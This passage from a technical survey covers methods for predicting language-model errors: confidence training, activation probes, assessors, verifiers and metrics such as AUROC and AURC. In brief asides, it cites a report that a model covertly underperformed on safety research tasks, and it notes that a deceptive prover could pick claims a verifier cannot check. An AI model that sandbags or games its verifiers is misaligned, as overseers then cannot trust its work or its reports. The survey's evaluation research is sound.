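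| Ranking | 0.24 | 34.0% | 42.8% |

The Brier reward gave by far the best calibration, and the ranking reward gave the lowest selective risk. To rule out differences in accuracy, Luo and colleagues compared stated confidence on questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong. With the correctness reward, average confidence was 1.00 on right answers and 0.98 on wrong ones. With the Brier reward, it was 0.45 and 0.39, close to stating one probability for everything. With the ranking reward, it was 0.89 and 0.52.

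For selective prediction, the ranking reward is the better choice here, since an operator can recalibrate the scores afterwards. Its advantage was smaller on six sets of other kinds of questions, where the area under the curve (lower is better) was 0.41 with the ranking reward and 0.44 without further training. Both other rewards gave slightly worse results than no further training.

Such a model may answer very few questions, as a medical test with 1,273 questions shows. None of the trained models answered more than 59% of the questions correctly, and the researchers wanted 75% accuracy on the accepted answers. The model trained on ranking reached 78.9% (30 of 38), but its accepted answers covered only 3.0% of the questions. The model trained with the Brier reward reached 72.2% (13 of 18) and covered 1.4%. If one more of those 18 answers had been right, the Brier model would have passed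 the target, so the test is weak evidence for either reward.

Both methods also need a program that can check the answers during training, so they can be used for tasks such as mathematics and short factual questions but not for open-ended writing or long conversations.

### What trained confidence measures

A model may learn to predict its errors on familiar questions without learning to recognise errors in general. Kadavath and colleagues saw signs of this in 2022 when they trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. Training on trivia helped the models predict their success at arithmetic, coding and story completion, but the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks.

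In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer examined what such training teaches. They adjusted 10 open-weight models and added a probe to each to estimate the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice question before the model answered. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different categories than the training questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 for the probes' estimates. Some of the gain may come from the switch to a probe rather than from the training, since the comparison changed both at once.

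The researchers then compared the trained confidence with two properties of each answer. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A confidence score that follows consistency would be the same in both cases.

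On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, Qwen3.5 9B's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics absent from its training questions, its confidence correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. It gave high confidence on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

The pattern held for most models. After training on arithmetic, models' confidence tracked their accuracy on arithmetic but tracked their consistency on science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as questions became less similar to the training data. Confidence also began to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy, and it tracked accuracy only on questions similar to the training data.

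Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn to detect how settled their own answer is, which works on any subject. They also learn how well they do on particular kinds of question, which an outside observer could learn from their record. If so, trained confidence on a new subject would miss errors that the model makes every time, as semantic entropy does, though it would take far less computation.

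The experiments cover small models that answered without writing out their reasoning, and they measure confidence only before the answer. A check made after the answer might detect more errors, since Kumaran and colleagues found that such a check draws on information that token probabilities lack. But Gemma's check still accepted most of its wrong answers, so the same doubt applies to later checks. An operator also cannot assume that stated confidence would reveal poor effort. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work without saying so.

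Before relying on the confidence a model has been trained to report, an operator should measure the error rate among its most confident answers separately for familiar and unfamiliar subjects. A single average could hide a group of questions that the model consistently gets wrong with high confidence.

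## Training a separate predictor of errors

An operator can also leave the main model unchanged and train a second, much smaller model on a record of the main model's right and wrong answers. The errors the second model can detect depend on the information it receives. A probe receives the main model's activations, an assessor receives only the input, and a verifier receives the finished answer. Verifiers are often ready-made language models that need no training. Unlike probes, assessors and verifiers work with models sold only as an online service.

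### How to build a probe

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of activations, often several thousand long. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) use one of these lists to estimate the probability that the model will succeed.

1. They run the model on questions with known answers and mark each answer right or wrong. They also save the activations at every layer for the last few tokens of the prompt. These are formatting tokens between the question and the reply, so the model has processed the whole question but has not yet written anything.
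2. They set aside 20% of the training questions for validation.
3. For each combination of layer and token position, they fit a logistic regression to the remaining questions.
4. They keep the combination with the highest AUROC on the validation questions.
5. They use the validation questions again to calibrate the probabilities, and then test the chosen probe once on new questions.

The logistic regression multiplies each activation h by a learned weight w, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

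P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_1 h_1 + … + w_d h_d + b)))

Here d is the number of activations and b is a constant, which some versions leave out. Suppose a probe uses only two activations, with weights of 1.5 and −2.0 and a constant of −0.2. If the activations for a question are 1.2 and 0.1, the sum is 1.4, the probability of a right answer is 0.80 and the error score is 0.20.

With thousands of activations and perhaps a few hundred labelled questions, a regression can fit the labels by coincidence. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the weights small, and choose its strength on the validation questions. Training one probe for each layer and token position gives 140 probes for a model with 28 layers and five positions. The best of so many may score well on the validation questions partly by chance, so the final test needs new questions.

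### Predicting success before the model answers

In *No Answer Needed* (September 2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues tested an even simpler probe. They averaged a model's activations over the questions it answered correctly and over those it answered wrongly. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new question's score is how far its activations lie along it. They trained the probe on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using activations at the last token of the question, from a layer usually between the middle of the network and its end.

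They then applied the probe to five other sets of questions without retraining it. For comparison, they trained an assessor on text embeddings of the same trivia questions and asked the models to state their confidence. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
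| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School mathematics word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor did slightly better than the probe on trivia, perhaps only because logistic regression makes better use of tens of thousands of labels than a difference of averages does. On other subjects, it lost most of its ability to predict errors. It had probably learned which trivia topics a model tends to get wrong, which doesn't help much in predicting arithmetic errors. The probe still worked on other factual questions and simple arithmetic, but it was barely better than guessing on multi-step word problems.

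Training the probe on more trivia questions did not help it predict errors on the word problems, where its score stayed near chance at every training size. On factual questions, it already worked well with 160 training examples, and 2,560 were as good as the full set of about 48,500. Probes trained on the word problems themselves predicted errors on them reasonably well, so the activations contain useful information about these problems, but in a different direction from the one that works for trivia.

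Part of the probe's performance may come from predicting refusals. Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer. The researchers counted these replies as wrong, and the probe tended to give those questions the lowest scores.

### Probes and long reasoning

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes directly on mathematics and code. For Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the probe's average AUROC over three sets of problems was 0.84. A classifier that used only the words in the problem reached 0.64, and one that used only the problem's length reached 0.61.

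Problem difficulty can differ between models and people. The researchers used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, and trained separate sets of probes to predict these ratings and the model's own success rate. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.83 to 0.87 for the human ratings and 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rates. Models evidently represent human difficulty more clearly than their own chance of success. Even so, for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a probe trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did.

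GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much reasoning it writes before answering. Going from the lowest to the highest raised its average accuracy on the three sets from 86.6% to 92.0%, but lowered the probe's average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. These averages are uncertain because one of the sets has only 30 problems. The model solved 28 of them at the highest setting, so one of the three AUROCs averaged to get 0.64 was calculated from only two errors.

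The competition problems give firmer evidence because they provide almost 3,000 test cases. On these, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Some of that fall may reflect better performance, since problems the model solves on every attempt can't be ranked against each other. Another likely reason is that success at the highest setting depends on a long chain of reasoning that the model hasn't written when the probe makes its prediction. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network gave an AUROC of 0.76 at the highest setting but a correlation of only 0.11 on the competition problems, so a more flexible probe is not a reliable fix.

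The study did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code. Given the results with trivia and word problems, an operator should assume it doesn't until a test shows otherwise.

### Which probes carry over to new questions

Studies of probes often change the activations, prompts, labels and test questions at once, which makes it hard to tell what helps. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) varied these choices separately. It compared 19 kinds of measurement from inside a model on seven question sets, using five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The probes ran after the model had answered, so they could also use activations from the answer.

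When the training and test questions came from the same set, a logistic regression on raw activations was hard to beat, as were attention patterns, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token. Most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labelled answers. Neural networks improved predictions from the weaker measurements but did little for the strong ones, and they generally made predictions worse on new kinds of question.

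Every probe did worse on a different question set, and worse still when the format also changed, for example from short answers to multiple choice. Probes that used raw activations lost much of their advantage. Performance fell less for probes that used compact summaries, such as the ten highest token probabilities or a measure of how much the activations vary between layers. This is probably because thousands of raw activations also reveal a question's subject and format, so a probe can learn that the model is bad at a certain kind of question. A probe given only a few numbers is less able to learn such shortcuts. The transfer tests used a single random seed, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact ranking.

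Probes trained on labels from a language-model judge predicted errors better than probes trained on word-overlap labels when the researchers tested both on the same labels. Asking the model for a one-sentence explanation before its answer usually made its errors harder to predict. Longer reasoning partly reversed this effect, but asking for the answer alone was the safest default.

A probe is most useful where repeated sampling fails. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, November 2026) added token probabilities and activations to an error predictor that used 20 sampled answers per question. On trivia, this raised the AUROC from 0.87–0.88 to 0.90–0.91 for three models. On multiple-choice questions, it added about 0.01 at most. On open questions, activations helped most with errors the model made confidently, which agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that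 probes held up best on errors a model repeats every time.

### How predictable models are from the question alone

An assessor's only evidence is the question and the model's past results. Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard to measure how far that evidence goes.

Researchers collected the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions from many disciplines. They converted the text of each question into numbers in four ways, ranging from counts of short word sequences to an OpenAI embedding. With each version, they trained three classifiers per model to predict its errors: two logistic regressions and one method that combines many decision trees. This gave 41 × 4 × 3 = 492 pairs of a language model and a classifier, which they tested on MMLU-Pro questions held back from training.

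Most of the assessors performed close to chance, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. No single way of representing the questions was consistently best.

PredictaBoard scores each pair of model and assessor with an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the model's accuracy on the questions the assessor accepts against the share it rejects. The curve starts at the model's accuracy on all the questions and, by convention, ends at 100% when the assessor rejects everything. It contains the same information as a risk-coverage curve, since rejection is 1 minus coverage and accuracy is 1 minus selective risk. The pair's score at a required accuracy is the largest share of questions it can answer while meeting that requirement. The area under the curve summarises performance over all accuracy requirements.

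The best pairs could answer a good share of the questions at a required accuracy of 80%. This was a modest target, since the most accurate model, a version of GPT-4o, already got 75% right without rejecting any questions. At 90% the share fell sharply, and above 95% it was close to zero for every pair. The best pair at 80% was not always the best at 90%.

A calculation shows why an AUROC of 0.7 lets a system answer so few inputs when accuracy requirements are strict. Suppose a model is 75% accurate, and the error scores of its right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the AUROC is 0.7. The system can then answer the following shares of its inputs.

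| Required accuracy | Share of inputs answered |
|---|---|
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 95% | 3% |

The curves overlap so much that many wrong answers have low error scores, and the system has to reject nearly everything to remove them.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also tested the assessors on unfamiliar questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 difficult tasks, mostly about reasoning. This test covered 38 models, leaving out the three versions of GPT-4o because their results were not available. The shares of answerable questions were lower than on MMLU-Pro, and the probabilities were less well calibrated. The pairs that did best on MMLU-Pro were not the best on BIG-Bench Hard, so an operator can't choose an assessor for new subjects by its results on familiar ones.

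The choice of models accounts for some of these poor results. Many of the 41 were small or experimental, and only fairly accurate models had assessors with a high AUROC. When a weak model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, it has often guessed, and an assessor can't predict which guesses will be right. For the weak models, richer descriptions of the questions made the predicted probabilities worse, which suggests that the assessors had memorised noise in the training data.

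Pacchiardi and colleagues also examined the most surprising cases for GPT-4o and its best assessor. The five wrong answers that the assessor had rated most likely to be right were mostly to short questions that looked easy. The five right answers it had rated least likely to be right were to long questions, many of them about law or engineering. The researchers conclude that the assessor's estimates were reasonable and that GPT-4o was at fault. Ten examples are too few to establish this, and they would look much the same if the assessor had mainly learned to associate long questions and certain subjects with errors.

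### Reusing results from other models

Training an assessor for one model requires testing that model on thousands of labelled questions, and the operator has to repeat the work whenever the supplier replaces the model. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo reduce this work by training one assessor for many models (*100 instances is all you need*, 2024).

One method trains an assessor, a separate model that predicts errors, on results from models that have already been tested on a large set of questions. About a hundred of those questions form a reference set, and each model's results on them, a list of ones and zeros, serve as its profile. The assessor receives a model's profile and a description of a new question, and learns to predict whether that model will answer it correctly. To use the assessor with a new model, an operator only has to run the model on the reference questions.

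The researchers tested the method on two sets of results, one from 30 models from several companies and the other from OpenAI's models up to early 2024 on 22 reasoning datasets. On familiar kinds of question, the shared assessor, which needs a model's results only on the reference questions, did about as well as assessors trained on the model's full results. Choosing the reference questions at random worked as well as more elaborate methods. All the assessors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, which remain their main weakness, and none was clearly best.

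Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to address that weakness in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026) by giving the assessor ratings of what each question demands instead of an embedding. GPT-4o rates each question against written rubrics for mental abilities, such as attention and verbal comprehension, and for areas of knowledge. Further scales cover features that make a question harder without testing an ability, such as its length, how unusual it is, and how difficult the answer is to guess. The assessor then learns from past results how each demand affects a model's chance of answering correctly.

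A legal question and a chemistry question may have very different embeddings but make similar demands on reasoning, so in principle an assessor trained on one could predict success on the other. The ratings also show an operator why the assessor expects a failure, for example because the question requires more specialist knowledge than the model usually shows. But at runtime another language model has to rate every input before the assessor can score it, which offsets some of the computation saved by predicting errors before the model answers. The researchers also tried DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as raters, and a good small rater would reduce this extra computation.

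### When checking is easier than answering

A verifier sees the finished answer, and for some tasks checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a program can run generated code or substitute a solution back into an equation. A verifier can also examine an argument one step at a time, and may detect that a sign changes between two lines of a derivation even if it couldn't produce the derivation itself.

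Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when the answer is a bare fact. If a model states that someone was born in 1912, a verifier can check this only if it has learned the person's birth year or can look it up. Otherwise, it can only judge how convincing the answer sounds, because there are no intermediate steps to examine and a wrong year can be as plausible as the right one.

Repeating the check doesn't help with errors that the verifier shares with the model. Repetition can help in interactive proofs, where a verifier questions a prover over several rounds. If a false claim survives each round with a probability of at most q, it survives T rounds with a probability of at most q^T. With q = 0.5, a false claim has at most a one in eight chance of surviving three rounds. But suppose that a model gives 100 wrong answers and the verifier shares the error behind 40 of them. Those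 40 survive however many rounds are run. If each round catches half of the remaining others, 70 wrong answers are left after one round and about 48 after three.

A verifier shares the most blind spots with the model it checks when the two are the same model. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma accepted 68% of its own wrong answers. A verifier from another developer may share fewer blind spots, though models trained on similar text can still learn the same misconceptions.

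### The prover-verifier study

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, May 2026) tests whether questioning an answer can show if it is right. One language model, the prover, picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five claims that can be checked separately. Another, the verifier, can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the exchange continues for up to 12 turns. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed its answer.

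The main test used GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. In a stricter version, Haiku had to make at least one challenge before accepting an answer. The researchers also had Sonnet act as both prover and verifier in a single reply. For a comparison without a verifier, they sampled eight answers from Sonnet and accepted the result only if all eight agreed. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of answers.

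| Method | Model calls per question | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Withheld | Wrong among withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku as verifier | about 3 | 152 | 24 (15.8%) | 46 | 22 |
| Haiku, at least one challenge | about 6 | 129 | 13 (10.1%) | 69 | 27 |
| Sonnet checks itself | 1 | 124 | 20 (16.1%) | 74 | 22 |
| Eight answers agree | 8 | 142 | 12 (8.5%) | 56 | 21 |

As the verifier, Haiku accepted 77% of the answers, and 84.2% of those were right. It caught just under half of the wrong answers. When Sonnet checked its own answers, it caught the same number of wrong ones but also withheld 52 right ones. Haiku withheld only 24 right answers, even though it is the weaker model.

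Agreement between eight samples gave a lower error rate than either version with Haiku. It also accepted more answers than the stricter version, but used eight calls instead of about six. Part of its advantage is that a majority vote picks better answers before any are rejected, with 165 of 198 right, compared with 152 and 158 for the Haiku versions. The best argument for the verifier here is the less strict version, which costs less because it uses about three calls, but accepts twice as many wrong answers as the agreement method.

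The two methods miss partly different errors. Sampling accepted 12 wrong answers, and the stricter verifier withheld the answer on 8 of those questions. When both methods accepted, 96.3% of the answers were right. An operator able to run both could use them together, but would then answer only 107 questions, or 54%.

Other pairs of models show that high accuracy among accepted answers doesn't prove that the verifier is good. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as prover and the small Gemini Flash-Lite as verifier, 97.3% of accepted answers were right. But the prover was right on 94.4% of all questions, and the verifier withheld 78 right answers to stop 8 wrong ones. With GPT-5.4 as prover and GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, the system stopped 42 of 44 errors but withheld 71 right answers, so it answered 43% of the questions.

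Sedoc and colleagues argue that verifiers can catch faulty reasoning even without much knowledge of the subject. They point to chemistry, where every answer that GPT-5.4-mini accepted was right. However, it accepted only about 15 answers, so the result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 18%.

### Verifiers out of their depth

A verifier can do worse than chance on questions beyond its knowledge. The researchers repeated the test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields.

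| Prover | Verifier | Coverage | Right among accepted | Right among withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

With Haiku as verifier, the withheld answers were correct more often than the accepted ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers on subjects it partly recognised and accepted answers it could not assess. The strongest pair separated right answers from wrong ones well overall, but 41% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

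Measuring the difference in accuracy between accepted and withheld answers requires knowing which answers in each group were right, although the study describes a shrinking difference as a warning sign that requires no correct answers. An operator therefore needs labelled cases from each subject the system handles to find where the verifier's verdicts stop being useful. The study also assumes that the prover defends the answer it considers best. A prover that tried to get a wrong answer accepted could choose claims the verifier cannot check.

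## Measuring and comparing error predictors

An operator choosing between error predictors needs to know how many errors each one would stop and how many correct answers it would withhold. No single number gives both, and published metrics can rank different predictors first on the same data.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and an error predictor flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It flags 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones, so only 17% of the answers a reviewer would have to check are errors. The other 770 answers contain 10 errors, an error rate of 1.3%, which is almost three quarters lower than the original 5%.

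### What AUROC leaves out

The results at one threshold are not enough to determine the AUROC. If the error scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC in this example is about 0.88. This value does not reflect the fact that most flags are false alarms, because AUROC measures how often a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, regardless of how many there are of each.

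Suppose the same predictor works equally well on a model that gets half its answers wrong. It still catches 80% of the errors and flags 20% of the right answers, and its AUROC is still 0.88. But now 80% of the flagged answers are errors, as are 20% of the unflagged answers.

This makes AUROC suitable for comparing predictors on models of different accuracy. Bernhardt and colleagues chose it for that reason, along with a second measure, the share of right answers a predictor flags when it catches 80% of the errors (20% in the example). When deciding about deployment, the operator also needs to know the model's error rate.

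The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the error rate. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of errors that the predictor flags. Agnimo and colleagues explain that a predictor that gives every answer the same score gets an area equal to the error rate. An area of 0.30 is therefore no better than guessing if 30% of the answers are wrong, but clearly better if 5% are.

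The precision of a measured AUROC depends mainly on how many answers there are of the rarer kind, right or wrong. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.88 from 50 errors and 950 right answers has a 95% margin of about ±0.06. With 5 errors in 1,000 answers, the margin is about ±0.2. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four error predictors on 200 trivia questions with two small models, which got 12 and 5 answers right. A simple score based on shared word sequences ranked first for one model, and semantic entropy ranked first for the other. But the 95% intervals were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide, so the test could not establish which predictor was better.

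### The area under the risk-coverage curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage. It therefore depends on both the model's accuracy and the predictor's ranking, and the two are hard to separate. Flagging answers at random gives an AURC equal to the model's error rate r. A perfect ranking gives:

lowest possible AURC = r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

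If 30% of a model's answers are wrong, even a perfect error predictor has an AURC of 0.050. Random flagging has the same AURC on a model with 5% of its answers wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that an ensemble can have a better risk-coverage curve than a single network just because it makes fewer errors.

Excess AURC subtracts the lowest possible AURC to isolate the predictor's contribution, but it still depends on the model's accuracy (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). Random flagging has an excess AURC of 0.049 at a 5% error rate and 0.250 at 30%. The prediction rejection ratio removes this dependence for random flagging by dividing by the gap between random flagging and a perfect ranking.

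All three metrics give great weight to errors that the predictor considers safe. If an operator ranks n answers from the lowest error score to the highest, a wrong answer at rank j adds this much to the AURC:

(1/n) × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n)

In a ranking of 1,000 answers, an error at rank 1 counts about 11 times as much as one at rank 500. In the following invented example, two predictors rank the same ten answers, three of which are wrong.

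| Predictor | Ranks of the wrong answers | AUROC | AURC | Selective risk at 40% coverage | Selective risk at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 10 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 25% | 12.5% |
| B | 5, 7, 8 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0% | 37.5% |

B is about twice as good as A by AURC. But an operator who has to answer 80% of requests should choose A, which lets through one error where B lets through three.

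Traub and colleagues found a similar conflict in real data. On CIFAR-10, AURC scored dropout sampling above a method with both higher accuracy and a better ranking. The cause was a handful of confident errors, out of 446, on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images. AURC can therefore magnify the effect of labelling mistakes.

### Counting missed errors among all answers

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the accepted errors by the number of all answers instead of the number of accepted ones. In the worked example, this generalized risk is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%, where the selective risk is 1.3%. Averaging it over all levels of coverage gives the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC:

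AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

AUGRC equals half the chance that, of two answers drawn at random, both are wrong, or only one is wrong and it has the lower error score. Under AUGRC, an error's weight falls steadily with its rank, so predictors A and B both score 0.115. Raising either the accuracy or the AUROC always improves AUGRC, which is not true of AURC. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

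The formula also means that AUGRC ranks two predictors on the same model exactly as AUROC does, because the model's accuracy is fixed. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, therefore reports AUROC and makes no further claim from AUGRC. In one of its comparisons, one score did better over the whole curve while the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at a single operating point, though neither difference was conclusive. AUGRC is most useful when the systems differ in accuracy, as an ensemble and a single network do.

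All of these areas count a trivial error the same as a disastrous one. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with right and wrong answers at the same ranks have the same AURC and excess AURC, however harmful each error is. The 10 errors that get through in the worked example could be the 10 most harmful of the 50. An operator who can estimate each error's harm should weight the errors by harm before computing the risk.

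### Coverage at a fixed risk

An operator who can tolerate a certain error rate wants to know how many answers the system can give without exceeding it. PredictaBoard measures this, and so does *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which calls it coverage at risk. If the error scores in the worked example follow bell curves, coverage is 77% at a selective risk of 1.3%, 70% at 1%, 49% at 0.5% and 12% at 0.1%.

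Conversely, one can fix the coverage and measure how much the risk falls. *SpanUQ* (2026) scores short stretches of text within an answer. Rejecting the most uncertain 20% lowered the human-judged error rate from 18.6% to 10.5%.

The largest coverage that meets a target risk on a test set is optimistic, because the threshold is chosen on the same cases. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which predicts errors in identifying molecules, chooses a threshold for each target risk and then reports the risk and coverage on separate data. These figures are closer to what an operator will get.

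The table gives the worked example's values on each metric, still assuming bell curves.

| Metric | What it measures | Example | Random flagging | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How often a wrong answer scores higher than a right one | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AURC | Average error rate among accepted answers | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| Excess AURC | AURC minus the lowest possible value | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0 |
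| Prediction rejection ratio | Share of the possible improvement over random flagging | 0.84 | 0 | 1 |
| AUGRC | Average share of all answers that are wrong and accepted | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Coverage at 1% risk | Share of inputs the system can answer | 70% | 0% | 96% |

### Target calibration error

A threshold chosen to give a 5% error rate may give 9% on new questions. Target calibration error measures this gap. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, define it as:

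TCE = average over targets α of |R(α) − α|

For each target error rate α, the threshold is set to accept as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate on a calibration set at or below α. R(α) is the selective risk at that threshold on test questions. If targets of 5%, 10% and 15% give selective risks of 9%, 12% and 14%, the gaps are 4, 2 and 1 percentage points, and the TCE is their mean, about 0.023.

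TCE doesn't distinguish a system that is too cautious from one that is too lenient, and higher coverage doesn't in itself improve the score. Operators should therefore read it together with the coverage at each target.

### Scores that should be probabilities

The Brier score also depends on whether error scores are accurate as probabilities. Suppose the predictor in the worked example gives each flagged answer a 17.4% chance of being wrong and every other answer 1.3%, which are the true frequencies. Its Brier score is 0.043. Giving all 1,000 answers a 5% chance would score 0.048, so a useful predictor looks only slightly better than a useless one when errors are rare. If the predictor instead used 80% and 20%, it would flag the same answers, but its Brier score would worsen to 0.16. Semantic entropy isn't a probability, so computing its Brier score requires converting it to one first.

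Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASₙ*, consider it a major flaw that AURC ignores this property. They start from costs. If an accepted error costs 1 and a rejection costs γ, the average cost per answer is:

cost = selective risk × coverage + γ × (1 − coverage)

In the worked example, this is 0.01 + 0.23γ, compared with 0.05 if the system accepts everything. Flagging is worthwhile only if γ is below 0.17, meaning the burden of handling a flagged answer is less than 17% of the harm from an error.

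When the error scores are true probabilities, each user can reject any answer whose score exceeds their own γ. Estienne and colleagues average the loss over all values of γ, with a parameter n that sets the weight on low values. At n = 0 the metric penalises confident errors most, and they recommend this setting where accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm. At n = 1, with an unlimited number of possible answers, the metric equals the error rate plus the Brier score. The Brier-based training reward described earlier optimises this sum.

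This argument is strongest for a service whose users differ in how much errors matter to them. A single operator who uses labelled cases to choose one threshold only needs a predictor that ranks inputs well by how likely the model is to get them wrong.

### What OpenHalDet found

In June 2026, Li and colleagues used AUROC to compare 16 error predictors in their benchmark, OpenHalDet. OpenHalDet covers 17 datasets and four main models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two from Llama and two from Qwen. All predictors scored the same answers, and those based on repeated sampling used the same five extra answers per question. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

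| Error predictor | Question answering | Answers from documents | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
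| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA, a supervised probe | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

On each of the four models, a supervised probe trained on answers labeled right or wrong had the highest average score over all datasets, between 0.75 and 0.78. The best predictor of any other kind scored 0.04 to 0.06 lower. Stated confidence averaged only 0.58 to 0.64.

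However, predictors that used activations did not always do well. CCS, which looks for a truth-related direction in the activations without using labels, averaged 0.57 to 0.60. On Llama 3.2 3B, predictors that used activations averaged 0.66, the same as those that used only text or token probabilities. The ranking also varied by model and task. On mathematics with Qwen3 14B, counting the words that sampled answers shared reached 0.82, while SAPLMA reached 0.77.

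Li and colleagues trained the probes on 60% of each dataset and tested them on another part of the same dataset. An operator may not have labels from the task the probe will be used for. Since probes do worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, these results indicate what a probe can do when trained with such labels.

Semantic entropy did much worse than in the *Nature* experiments, where its AUROC averaged 0.79. One likely reason is that answers to mathematics problems included the working, and two right answers with different working may not entail each other. On trivia, its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.79, depending on the model.

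The weakest results may also look better than they should. Li and colleagues applied a common rule to decide whether a high or low score meant "wrong", and none of the AUROCs they report is below 0.50. Predictors close to guessing should sometimes fall below 0.50 by chance, so the rule probably reversed some of their scores.

The four models are small by current standards, but Li and colleagues also ran seven of the datasets on Llama 3.3 70B, and the methods ranked in a similar order. The best probe averaged 0.80, perplexity 0.72, stated confidence 0.71 and semantic entropy 0.62. The benchmark includes no closed commercial models.

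Repeated sampling took the most time. On Llama 3.2 3B, scoring 100 answers took about 5 seconds with perplexity or SAPLMA and 11 seconds with stated confidence. Having the model judge its own answers took 174 seconds because it wrote a longer reply. Most methods that drew five extra answers took between 434 and 453 seconds. Nearly all of that time went into generating the answers, since semantic entropy took only about 9 seconds longer than a method with almost no comparison step.

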